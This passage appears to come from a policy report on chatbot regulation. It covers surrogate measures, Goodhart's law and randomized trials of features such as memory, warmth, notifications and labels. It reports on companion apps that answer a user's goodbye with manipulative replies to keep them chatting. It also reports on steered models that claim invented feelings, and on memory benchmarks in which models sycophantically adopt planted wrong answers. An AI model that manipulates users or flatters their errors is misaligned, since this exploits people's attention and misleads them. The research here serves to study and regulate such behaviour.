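The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing whether the patient took the drug should not improve our prediction of the outcome. For chatbots, two similar users who get no notifications should be equally well off, whether their apps never sent any or stopped because of a law. If companies replaced the lost notifications with characters that plead with users at every goodbye, the two users would fare differently and the condition would fail.

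*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even meeting it is not enough to justify causal claims. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that later work found Prentice's approach does not support them. Patients with different surrogate values may also differ in unmeasured ways.

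The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. According to Fleming and Powers, more than 250,000 US patients a year received two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed their irregular beats, which was the surrogate for a lower risk of sudden death.

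Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent). The death rate was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The researchers could not explain how the drugs increased these deaths.

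Fleming and Powers attribute such failures to "off-target" effects, which are effects of a treatment that the surrogate does not capture. Rules about chatbots could have them too. For example, Roeingh worries that a chatbot without memory would miss a child's earlier warning signs, and an auditor who checked only the memory switch would not notice this.

A surrogate can correlate with better health among treated patients and still mislead about whether the treatment helps. In a trial of 1,233 people with kidney failure, doctors gave one group a higher dose of a drug that raises the level of red blood cells. Patients with higher levels did better in both groups, yet the high-dose group as a whole had 30 percent more deaths and heart attacks. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a broader pattern in medicine, in which proposed surrogates usually predict how individual patients will do but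 less often predict whether a treatment will help. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate health benefits by more than 40 percent.

Some surrogates do work. Fleming and Powers describe how researchers validated blood pressure as a surrogate in randomized trials of 500,000 patients in total, separately for several classes of drug. Lowering blood pressure reliably predicted fewer strokes, but it predicted heart attacks less well and heart failure poorly. No chatbot feature has nearly this much evidence behind it. These results also suggest that regulators should name the harm they have in mind, because a feature that leads to overuse may have no effect on false beliefs.

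Results for one kind of product may also not hold for another. Statins improve cholesterol levels and prevent heart disease, but when researchers added torcetrapib, a different kind of cholesterol drug, to statins, cholesterol improved further but more patients died. Similarly, evidence about notifications from romantic companion chatbots might be of little use in judging notifications from a homework assistant.

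### Goodhart's law

The patients in CAST were not trying to deceive anyone, but a measure can become unreliable in further ways once people have a reason to change it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

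The mildest form of Goodhart's law is *regressional*. Suppose a checklist gives each product a safety score equal to its true safety plus random error. Products with very high scores will tend to be safe, but error will also tend to have raised their scores. If safety and error are normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a product that scores 4 has an expected safety of only 2. A regulator who picks the top scorers still gets safer products than average, but they are less safe than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

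In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range of values fails outside it. Researchers might find that people who use a companion app for 20 minutes a day are less lonely than people who use it for an hour. They couldn't infer from this what a hard limit of 5 minutes would do. Some users might spend more time with friends, while others might install several apps to get around the limit.

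In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the visible feature and harm. If a regulator orders every company to turn off notifications, it can no longer use notifications to judge how a company treats its users.

The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with different goals, like the 12 companies in the worked example that dropped the feature and kept the harmful behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with a story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The story may not be true, but companies in other industries have adjusted their products to a checklist. This variant should worry chatbot regulators most, because a company knows what the regulator checks and knows far more about its own product than the regulator does.

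In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Unless very large gaps are extremely rare, strong pressure on the measure is more likely to backfire, because the products with the best scores may be the ones whose scores are most wrong. The worked example shows the weak form, since 20 products are harmful both before and after. It would show the strong form if companies replaced their notifications with something worse, such as a character that threatens to hurt itself when the user leaves.

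### What companies stop doing

A checklist can also do damage if companies neglect other work to satisfy it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers based on test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

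Suppose that a test measures basic skills perfectly but does not measure higher-order thinking at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus rate is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The C terms come from the teacher's cost of effort, and their ratio is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If the ratio is one half and thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the formula gives 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so the school would do better to pay no bonus.

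Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is the best contract if effort moves freely between the two tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Any bonus would draw all the effort away from the task that nobody can measure. This assumes that people will do some of the work without a bonus, as many teachers do. If a chatbot company was never going to test how its model treats distressed users, rewarding it for visible features can't reduce that testing.

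For companies that do care, the size of the problem depends on how much work the checklist takes. Changing a notification default should take an engineer very little time, so it is unlikely to crowd out much other work. Preparing for an audit of internal controls could occupy a small safety team for months that it might otherwise have spent reading long conversations to see where the model goes wrong. The multitask model is therefore a stronger argument against elaborate documentation than against simple settings. The two kinds of work can also help each other. A company that builds a reliable age check to comply with the law can also use it to give children a more cautious model. In that case, the ratio in the formula is negative, which strengthens the case for rewarding the measured task.

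The same paper also offers a reason to restrict features. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. Employers who can't measure a worker's main task well should therefore put tighter limits on what else the worker does, such as personal business on company time. For a chatbot company, the competing activity is keeping people in the app. Since nobody can easily measure and reward users' well-being, it may make sense to take away some of the company's tools for holding their attention. Removing a tool works only if the company has no other that is nearly as good.

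### The case for simple rules

Rules about features can fail in many ways, but the main argument for them is that the alternatives also have serious problems. Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which settle in advance what is allowed, from *standards*, which leave much of that to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. In California's SB 1119, the notification default is a rule and "reasonable measures" is a standard.

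Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules are typically more expensive to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards are more expensive to follow and enforce, because companies have to guess what they require and courts have to decide case by case. Lawmakers pay to write a rule once, while the costs of interpreting a standard recur with every product, so a rule makes more sense when many companies face the same question. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A two-person startup can understand "notifications off" without a lawyer, but it would struggle to predict what a judge will consider reasonable five years from now.

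Regulators can also enforce a rule about a feature before anyone is hurt, because a tester can find a violation on the day a product launches. If the law instead penalizes companies for making users emotionally dependent, someone may have to become dependent first, which could take months, and then prove that the chatbot caused it. The company will argue, perhaps correctly, that the person was already lonely.

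Regulators can also choose between *design standards*, which specify how to build a product, and *performance standards*, which specify the result it must achieve. Performance standards give companies more freedom to find better solutions. They can also be precise. For example, a law could limit a chatbot to expressing romantic interest in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with children. But to be 95 percent confident that a chatbot met this limit, a tester would need about 3,000 independent conversations in which it never expressed romantic interest. The regulator would also have to decide which conversations to test, and would still be measuring what the chatbot says rather than what happens to the child.

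A simple rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. In the worked example, these are the 54 harmless products with a flag and the 4 harmful products without one. Lawmakers can reduce such errors by adding detail. Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards, since a rule can be as complicated as its drafters like. But detail makes a rule harder to check, as with the exceptions in California's definition of memory.

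How much error is acceptable depends on how the rule affects harmless products. A default that a parent can change in a minute is a minor inconvenience for most families, so it could be worthwhile even if only a quarter of the products it affects are dangerous, as long as the feature causes some of the harm. A ban that parents cannot lift needs much better evidence.

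## Experiments that change a feature and measure users

The most reliable way to learn whether a chatbot feature harms people is to randomly give it to some users and not others. Random assignment spreads lonely people and heavy users about evenly between the groups, so any later difference between them probably comes from the feature. Few researchers have done this with chatbots. The most useful trial so far tested memory, which will be off by default for children in California. It also tested how strongly the chatbot was designed to befriend users, which no settings page shows.

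### Memory and manner

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how relationship-seeking each person's chatbot was, whether the person discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91 percent reached the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87 percent of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

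The chatbot was Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has released. The researchers changed its manner with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers v added to the model's activations at one layer while it runs. The activations A became A + λv, where λ sets the vector's strength. The researchers trained v on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold one more likely. With λ at 1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences it had never had and showed a personal interest in the user. At 0 the model was unchanged, and at −1 it was formal and distant.

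A system prompt can also make a chatbot warm, but users can override it by asking for a different style. When the researchers simulated users who did this halfway through a conversation, the prompted models' scores for relationship-seeking moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for strongly steered models.

Kirk and colleagues compared the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100. People who had talked to a warm version scored 6 points higher on separation distress, measured by asking participants each week how sad they were that the conversations had finished. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and relied on the chatbot slightly more. Because the cold versions were deliberately cold, the gap between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one may well be smaller.

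Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. This makes it hard to write a rule about warmth, because toning down an effusive character could make users more attached. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, not far below the peak.

Users' enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions. In the first session, users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Separation distress rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, because they liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to stop. They estimate that one extra person shows this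 pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. This classification is far from a clinical diagnosis. It used only the direction of each person's trend, so a slight change counted as much as a large one.

The warm versions had no measurable effect on users' mental health or social lives. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can make people attached to it, but does not show that the attachment hurt them within a month.

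Memory had much less effect. The chatbot with memory received written summaries of earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. People noticed, rating it 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33 for the chatbot without memory. Yet memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of attachment and related measures but mostly had no effect on them. Memory moved people 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, while the warm manner moved them more than 14. With about 1,000 people in each memory group, the trial would probably have detected an effect of more than a few points.

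A tester could have found a memory setting in a product like this one, but could not have seen λ in any setting. Turning memory off for everyone would probably have left most of the difference in attachment. To find that difference, an auditor would have had to sample conversations and score their warmth, which Kirk and colleagues did with another language model.

Users can even mistake a warm manner for memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, found a similar gap between what users perceived and what the software did in Lita, a companion that they built and ran for a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to build up a model of each user's habits. But the software that merged new observations with old ones relied on spaces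 between words, which the Japanese entries didn't have, and the store discarded 74 percent of its observations. Users still gave a middling score to the statement that Lita understood their interests. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a product's memory works.

These findings do not show that memory is harmless. It can expose private information, which the trial did not measure, and a chatbot has much less to remember after a month of short chats than after a year of nightly ones. The people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, some of whom valued being remembered, had already fallen for a chatbot, so memory may matter a great deal to a few people and barely change an average over 2,000. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from users' wearable devices with one that did not. Users found the first more personal, and members of both groups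 wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations.

### Voice, topic and heavy use

Kirk and colleagues found that the topic of conversation mattered more than memory. People who discussed their emotions relied on the chatbot almost 9 points more than people who discussed policy, and ended the month in marginally worse emotional health. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied both the topic and the chatbot's voice. Their 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some spoke to a more expressive one. Within each group, some chose their own subjects, while others received a daily prompt on a personal or an impersonal topic.

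In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The largest difference was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. These results came from an analysis that adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which is a problem because the voice itself affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time therefore compares someone who typed for six minutes a day, and was more engaged than most of the text group, with a typical user of the expressive voice. This loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

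The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of the assigned voices or topics on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In the experiment, voice kept people in the app longer, though speaking may simply take more time than typing.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also been lonelier by the fourth, without either causing the other.

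The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens after an hour, which matters for time limits such as the one-hour sessions in California's law. To test a limit, researchers would need to impose it on some users at random and follow both groups, recording what the limited users did instead of chatting. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

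### A companion app against word games

Every participant in the Fang trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one at all made people lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

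The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported more desire for company and support than the players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end. People who came to see Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their social lives more, usually for the better. The researchers did not assign people to see it that way, so this is another correlation.

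Four weeks after the study, 40 of the 65 Wordle players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while 14 of the 65 Replika users had kept chatting. Replika was much less habit-forming than Wordle for people who had not sought out a companion.

The trial tested a whole product, including its persona and whatever memory and notifications came with it, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. With only about 78 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times larger than the wellbeing effects that Kirk and colleagues were able to rule out. Guingrich and Graziano split the Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people and found no difference in how much the app affected their social lives, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this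 small.

Other experiments have been less reassuring. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment from the economic research network CESifo, which followed more than 12,000 French adults and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues in which people encouraged to use chatbots socially became more attached to them but not more dependent. These studies help show whether chatbots are harmful in general, but not which feature a regulator should restrict.

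### What happens when users say goodbye

Experiments on how an AI companion replies to a goodbye show the clearest effect of a single change. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by De Freitas and colleagues, first measured how common manipulative replies are in six real apps. PolyBuzz gave one in 59 percent of its 200 test conversations, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.AI in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent, an average of 37 percent across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, never gave one. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

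Replika and Flourish each offer a single supportive companion, while the other four apps have many characters to choose from. A checklist that sorted apps by kind of persona would put Replika and Flourish together, although Replika often pressured users to stay and Flourish did not. The replies that pressured users appeared after only four exchanges, so an auditor can find this difference without spending weeks with each app.

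The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on those in the audit. A prominent button let people leave at once, but they could keep talking for up to 10 minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended in either a manipulative reply or a control reply more neutral than the friendly farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

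| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
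| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The most effective reply made people curious, and several of the others made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain any of the extra time. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

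The "one more thing" message kept people longest, yet those who read it were no more likely to want to quit the app, or to warn others about it, than people who read the neutral message. Regulators who wait for complaints would therefore hear about a companion that describes grabbing the user's arm, but might not hear about one that makes the user curious. Companies that watch their cancellation rates also have little reason to drop the "one more thing" message.

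A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the message worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so the effect does not depend on a long relationship. But people stayed only about 80 seconds longer on average, and they were paid participants using a chatbot that was new to them. The experiments show that a chatbot's wording can keep people talking after they meant to leave, which is a small and direct form of overuse. They did not measure emotional dependence, and nobody has shown that the extra time adds up over months.

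A rule about goodbyes would also miss many exits, because people often close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye 12 to 23 percent of the time. That share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so the rule would apply most often to the heaviest users.

### Notifications

No published experiment seems to have randomly switched notifications on or off in a companion app or a general assistant and measured overuse or emotional dependence. California has nevertheless written a default for notifications. The closest evidence comes from health chatbots, whose makers send reminders to increase use.

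Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, planned to send notifications to a random half of the people using a mental-health chatbot in Hong Kong, but a coding error broke the random assignment. They sent none to the first batch of recruits, noticed that few were finishing the sessions, and sent daily emails to the second batch, who completed significantly more sessions. The two batches joined at different times and may have differed in other ways, so the emails may not explain the difference. The chatbot also followed a script with preset answers, and the emails came from the researchers rather than from a chatbot character saying it missed the user.

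Two other studies suggest that messages can bring people back, but neither isolates the cause very well. *ComPeer* (2024) compared a support chatbot that starts conversations with one that waits for the user. In one week with 24 people, the chatbot that started conversations got more interaction and helped people manage stress better. In *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)*, a pilot of a depression chatbot in rural India, patients opened the chatbot within an hour of 277 of 1,835 reminders (15 percent). Some of them would have opened it then anyway, and others may have opened it hours later because of the reminder.

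People don't always become attached to a chatbot that contacts them first. Ikeda and Ishikawa tested Lita, a companion chatbot that regularly started conversations, on their colleagues. When asked after a month whether they would miss it, the colleagues gave an average answer about a quarter of the way up the scale, and one described it as a drifting ghost. Since nobody used a version that didn't start conversations, we can't tell from this study whether the messages made people more or less attached.

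A company could run a proper trial cheaply by turning notifications off for a random set of adult users, then comparing their time in the app, their sleep and their reliance on the chatbot with everyone else's. Companies routinely run such comparisons on other changes, but they usually measure how many people return, and they rarely publish the results.

### Human-like personas and AI labels

Kirk and colleagues also provide the best evidence on personas. People who used a warm version for a month rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious than people who used a cold one did. They also scored 5 points higher on the belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, although most still doubted it. A single session had no such effect on this belief. The warm persona therefore changed what people believed about chatbots in general, a harm that laws on personas are meant to prevent.

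However, the steering vector increased humour, invented experiences, simulated feelings and sycophancy all at once. Sycophancy on a standard test rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting used to 89 percent at the warmest. Nobody can tell from this trial whether banning claims of emotion, as New York does for minors, would be enough if the chatbot stayed funny and flattering. It also seems that no trial has compared the same model with and without a name, a face or a backstory and tracked users' emotional dependence for weeks.

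Many laws respond to human-like personas by requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label that does this, just before the European Union's requirement took effect in August 2026. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, both marking the chatbot as AI. The last group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so.

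The chatbot moved the first group's opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 and the second group's by 13.1. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference between the groups of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and their test ruled out a larger one. The label did not make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it. Showing people the instructions cut the effect to 6.3 points.

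The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 percent in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Poor design is an unlikely explanation, because nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label.

This experiment measured political persuasion in a single short chat, so it offers only indirect evidence about companions. Someone who talks to a companion every night may be attached to it while knowing that it is software. Kirk and colleagues shifted beliefs about whether AI can feel, which an "AI-generated" banner does not address. A reminder that the character has no feelings and will not notice the user's absence might work better, or it might upset people who depend on it. No published trial seems to have tested recurring reminders on people attached to a companion,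 or on children.

### Adults, short trials and rare harms

The main trials all recruited adults, but the strictest rules protect children. A 13-year-old might respond more strongly to a warm chatbot than a 40-year-old would, or might find the warmth embarrassing. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to give children a chatbot designed to make them attached, but they could safely test protective changes, such as turning off notifications for some teenagers who already use an app.

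The longest of these trials lasted five weeks, and longer studies mostly do not use random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who responded, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study links sustained chatbot companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for likely differences between people who dropped out and those who stayed, but they could not assign people to have a companion for a year.

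Most outcomes also come from questionnaires, which record what people are willing to say about themselves. Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour at the end of the month, when they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four percent said goodbye. Participants did so most often with the moderately warm versions, but also quite often with the coldest, so the warm and cold groups did not differed significantly overall. The behaviour supports the idea that moderate warmth attracts users most, but it does not confirm the simple gap between warm and cold versions found in the questionnaires.

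Severe harm is too rare for any of these trials to measure. If a chatbot pushed 1 user in 10,000 into a crisis each month, a trial with 2,000 people would have an 18 percent chance of including a single case, and one case would not be enough to establish that the chatbot was responsible. Participants in the Kirk trial could press a button to report harm, but they used it only for technical problems. Even if everyone who was seriously harmed had reported it, zero reports among 1,996 people would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 670, or about 150,000 people in a product with 100 million users.

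## Tests that change a feature and measure the model's answers

Tests on the model alone are much cheaper than trials with people, which are slow and usually miss rare harms. A researcher asks a chatbot the same questions with a feature on and then off, and counts how many answers change. Because the questions stay the same, the feature probably caused any difference larger than the chatbot's normal variation between tries. Researchers can also simulate situations that would be unethical to create with real people, such as a long conversation with someone who is suicidal.

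Most of these tests measure sycophancy, and the feature they cover best is memory.

### Planting a false belief

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory makes chatbots repeat their users' mistakes. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, built a benchmark called MIST from 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. It works in four steps:

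1. A language model reads a question and its correct answer, picks a wrong answer, and writes a misconception that would lead someone to it. For example, adenine pairs with thymine in DNA, but the planted answer is uracil and the misconception is that adenine pairs with uracil in all nucleic acids.
2. Two models act out an earlier chat, with four messages each. One plays a user who states the misconception as fact and sticks to it, and the other plays an assistant that politely corrects it.
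3. A memory system processes the chat and stores short notes about it.
4. The model being tested gets the notes along with the original question. For comparison, it also answers with no history at all, and with the full chat in place of the notes.

The main measure is

sycophancy rate = P(y = y* | y⁰ = ŷ)

Here y⁰ is the model's answer with no history, ŷ is the correct answer, y is the answer with the chat or the notes, and y* is the planted wrong answer. The rate includes only questions that the model answers correctly with no history. If a model gets 190 dilemmas right with no history and switches to the planted answer on 76 of them, its rate is 40 percent.

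In March 2026, Bensal and colleagues ran five models with three commercial memory systems. The rates for the moral dilemmas were:

| Model | Full chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

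Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never switched when it had the whole chat, but it switched 25 times as often with notes from Mem0.

Some of the moral answers counted as wrong are debatable. In one dilemma, a bully demands everyone's lunch money. The benchmark counts standing up to him as correct and running away as the planted mistake, though many parents would tell their child to leave. A chatbot that remembers a user prefers to avoid confrontation and advises them to leave has arguably done nothing wrong. The rates are therefore a better measure of how far memory shifts answers towards the user's view than of how often memory makes answers worse.

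The science and medical questions have clearer answers, and memory had less effect on them. Mem0 raised GPT-5.2's rate from 4.9 to 7.8 percent and Qwen 3.5's from 7.1 to 17.9 percent. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper also reports that GPT-5.2 abandoned correct answers less often than it switched to the planted ones, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. On a separate set of maths questions, which GPT-5.2 nearly always got right, memory made no real difference.

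### Why the notes mislead

To find out what goes wrong when software turns a full chat into notes, Bensal and colleagues varied the content and the surrounding instructions separately. With the same minimal instructions, the sycophancy rate on the dilemmas was 27.7 percent with the notes and 12.6 percent with the full chat. The instructions had a smaller effect; presenting the full chat as "memories" raised its rate to 21.4 percent.

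This is probably because Mem0 and MemOS take their notes mainly from what the user wrote. A note might record that the user believes adenine pairs with uracil and leave out the assistant's corrections. Zep seems to keep more of both sides of the conversation. When the researchers replaced an assistant that agreed with the user with one that challenged the mistake, Zep's rate on the dilemmas fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent, while Mem0's barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 percent. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent only when the user admitted the mistake.

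The researchers tried three fixes on Mem0 with GPT-5.2, whose rate on the dilemmas started at 41.0 percent. Warning the model that memories may contain misconceptions cut the rate to 26.5 percent. Relabelling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would keep them, cut it to 20.3 percent. Replacing the notes with an ordinary summary of both sides cut it most, to 12.8 percent, and slightly improved the model's score on a separate test of factual recall. A company could cut the rate by about two thirds this way without changing anything on the settings page.

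Memory can also help. When the earlier chat stated the correct view, GPT-5.2 used notes from Mem0 to answer correctly about 87 percent of the dilemmas and 38 percent of the science questions that it had got wrong without them. The first figure is imprecise because GPT-5.2 had got only about 10 dilemmas wrong. A rule that turns memory off would remove these corrections as well as the errors that memory causes.

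### How much "memory on" tells an auditor

Two products could both run Claude Sonnet 4.6 and show the same memory switch turned on, yet have sycophancy rates of 16 and 40 percent on the same dilemmas. If the products also use different models, the rates can range from 16 percent for Claude with Zep to 70 percent for Kimi with Mem0. An auditor who records only that memory is on would give all of these products the same result.

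*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models identical memories and tested them on 200 cases in which a stored belief might bias the answer to a neutral question. With one try per case, GPT-5.2 gave a sycophantic answer in 36 percent of cases and Grok 4 in 99 percent. With the memories removed, the average across five models was about 30 percent. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made other models fail. The grading model was given the memories even when the chatbot was not, which may have inflated the 30 percent.

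Pulipaka and colleagues tested a retrieval filter that admits only memories similar enough to the user's question. As they raised its threshold from 0 to 60 percent similarity, sycophantic failures fell from 88 to 14 percent. But the chatbot also stopped using memories that would have helped, and its failures on questions that needed them rose from 20 to 97 percent. At the strictest setting, users would still see memory switched on, but the chatbot would remember almost nothing useful.

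An outside tester can't see a similarity threshold or find out which messages the software takes notes from, but can still run a version of MIST with ordinary accounts. The tester states a false belief in one conversation, asks the related question in a new one, and compares the answer with a fresh account's answer. About 50 suitable questions per product would usually be enough to tell a 40 percent rate from a 16 percent rate. A small team could do this in a few days.

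### Agreement and mirroring in real histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses chat histories from real people, whereas MIST and PersistBench use invented users. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State University, had 38 US college students use the study's chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI, with an average of 90 queries each. They then gave these histories to other models and measured two kinds of sycophancy separately.

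The study measured excessive agreement using 10 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Five models answered with no history, a student's full history, a short profile based on that history, and unrelated text about as long as the full history.

The profile usually had the largest effect. It added an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while the full history added 12, 2 and 4. For Llama 4 Scout, the full history added 25 points and the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may account for some of its effect.

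Bensal and colleagues also found that distilled notes increased sycophancy more than the full conversation did. This makes California's removal of the word "analysis" from its definition of memory more important. If a court accepted that an inferred profile is not memory, the law would not cover the form of memory that caused the most sycophancy in both studies.

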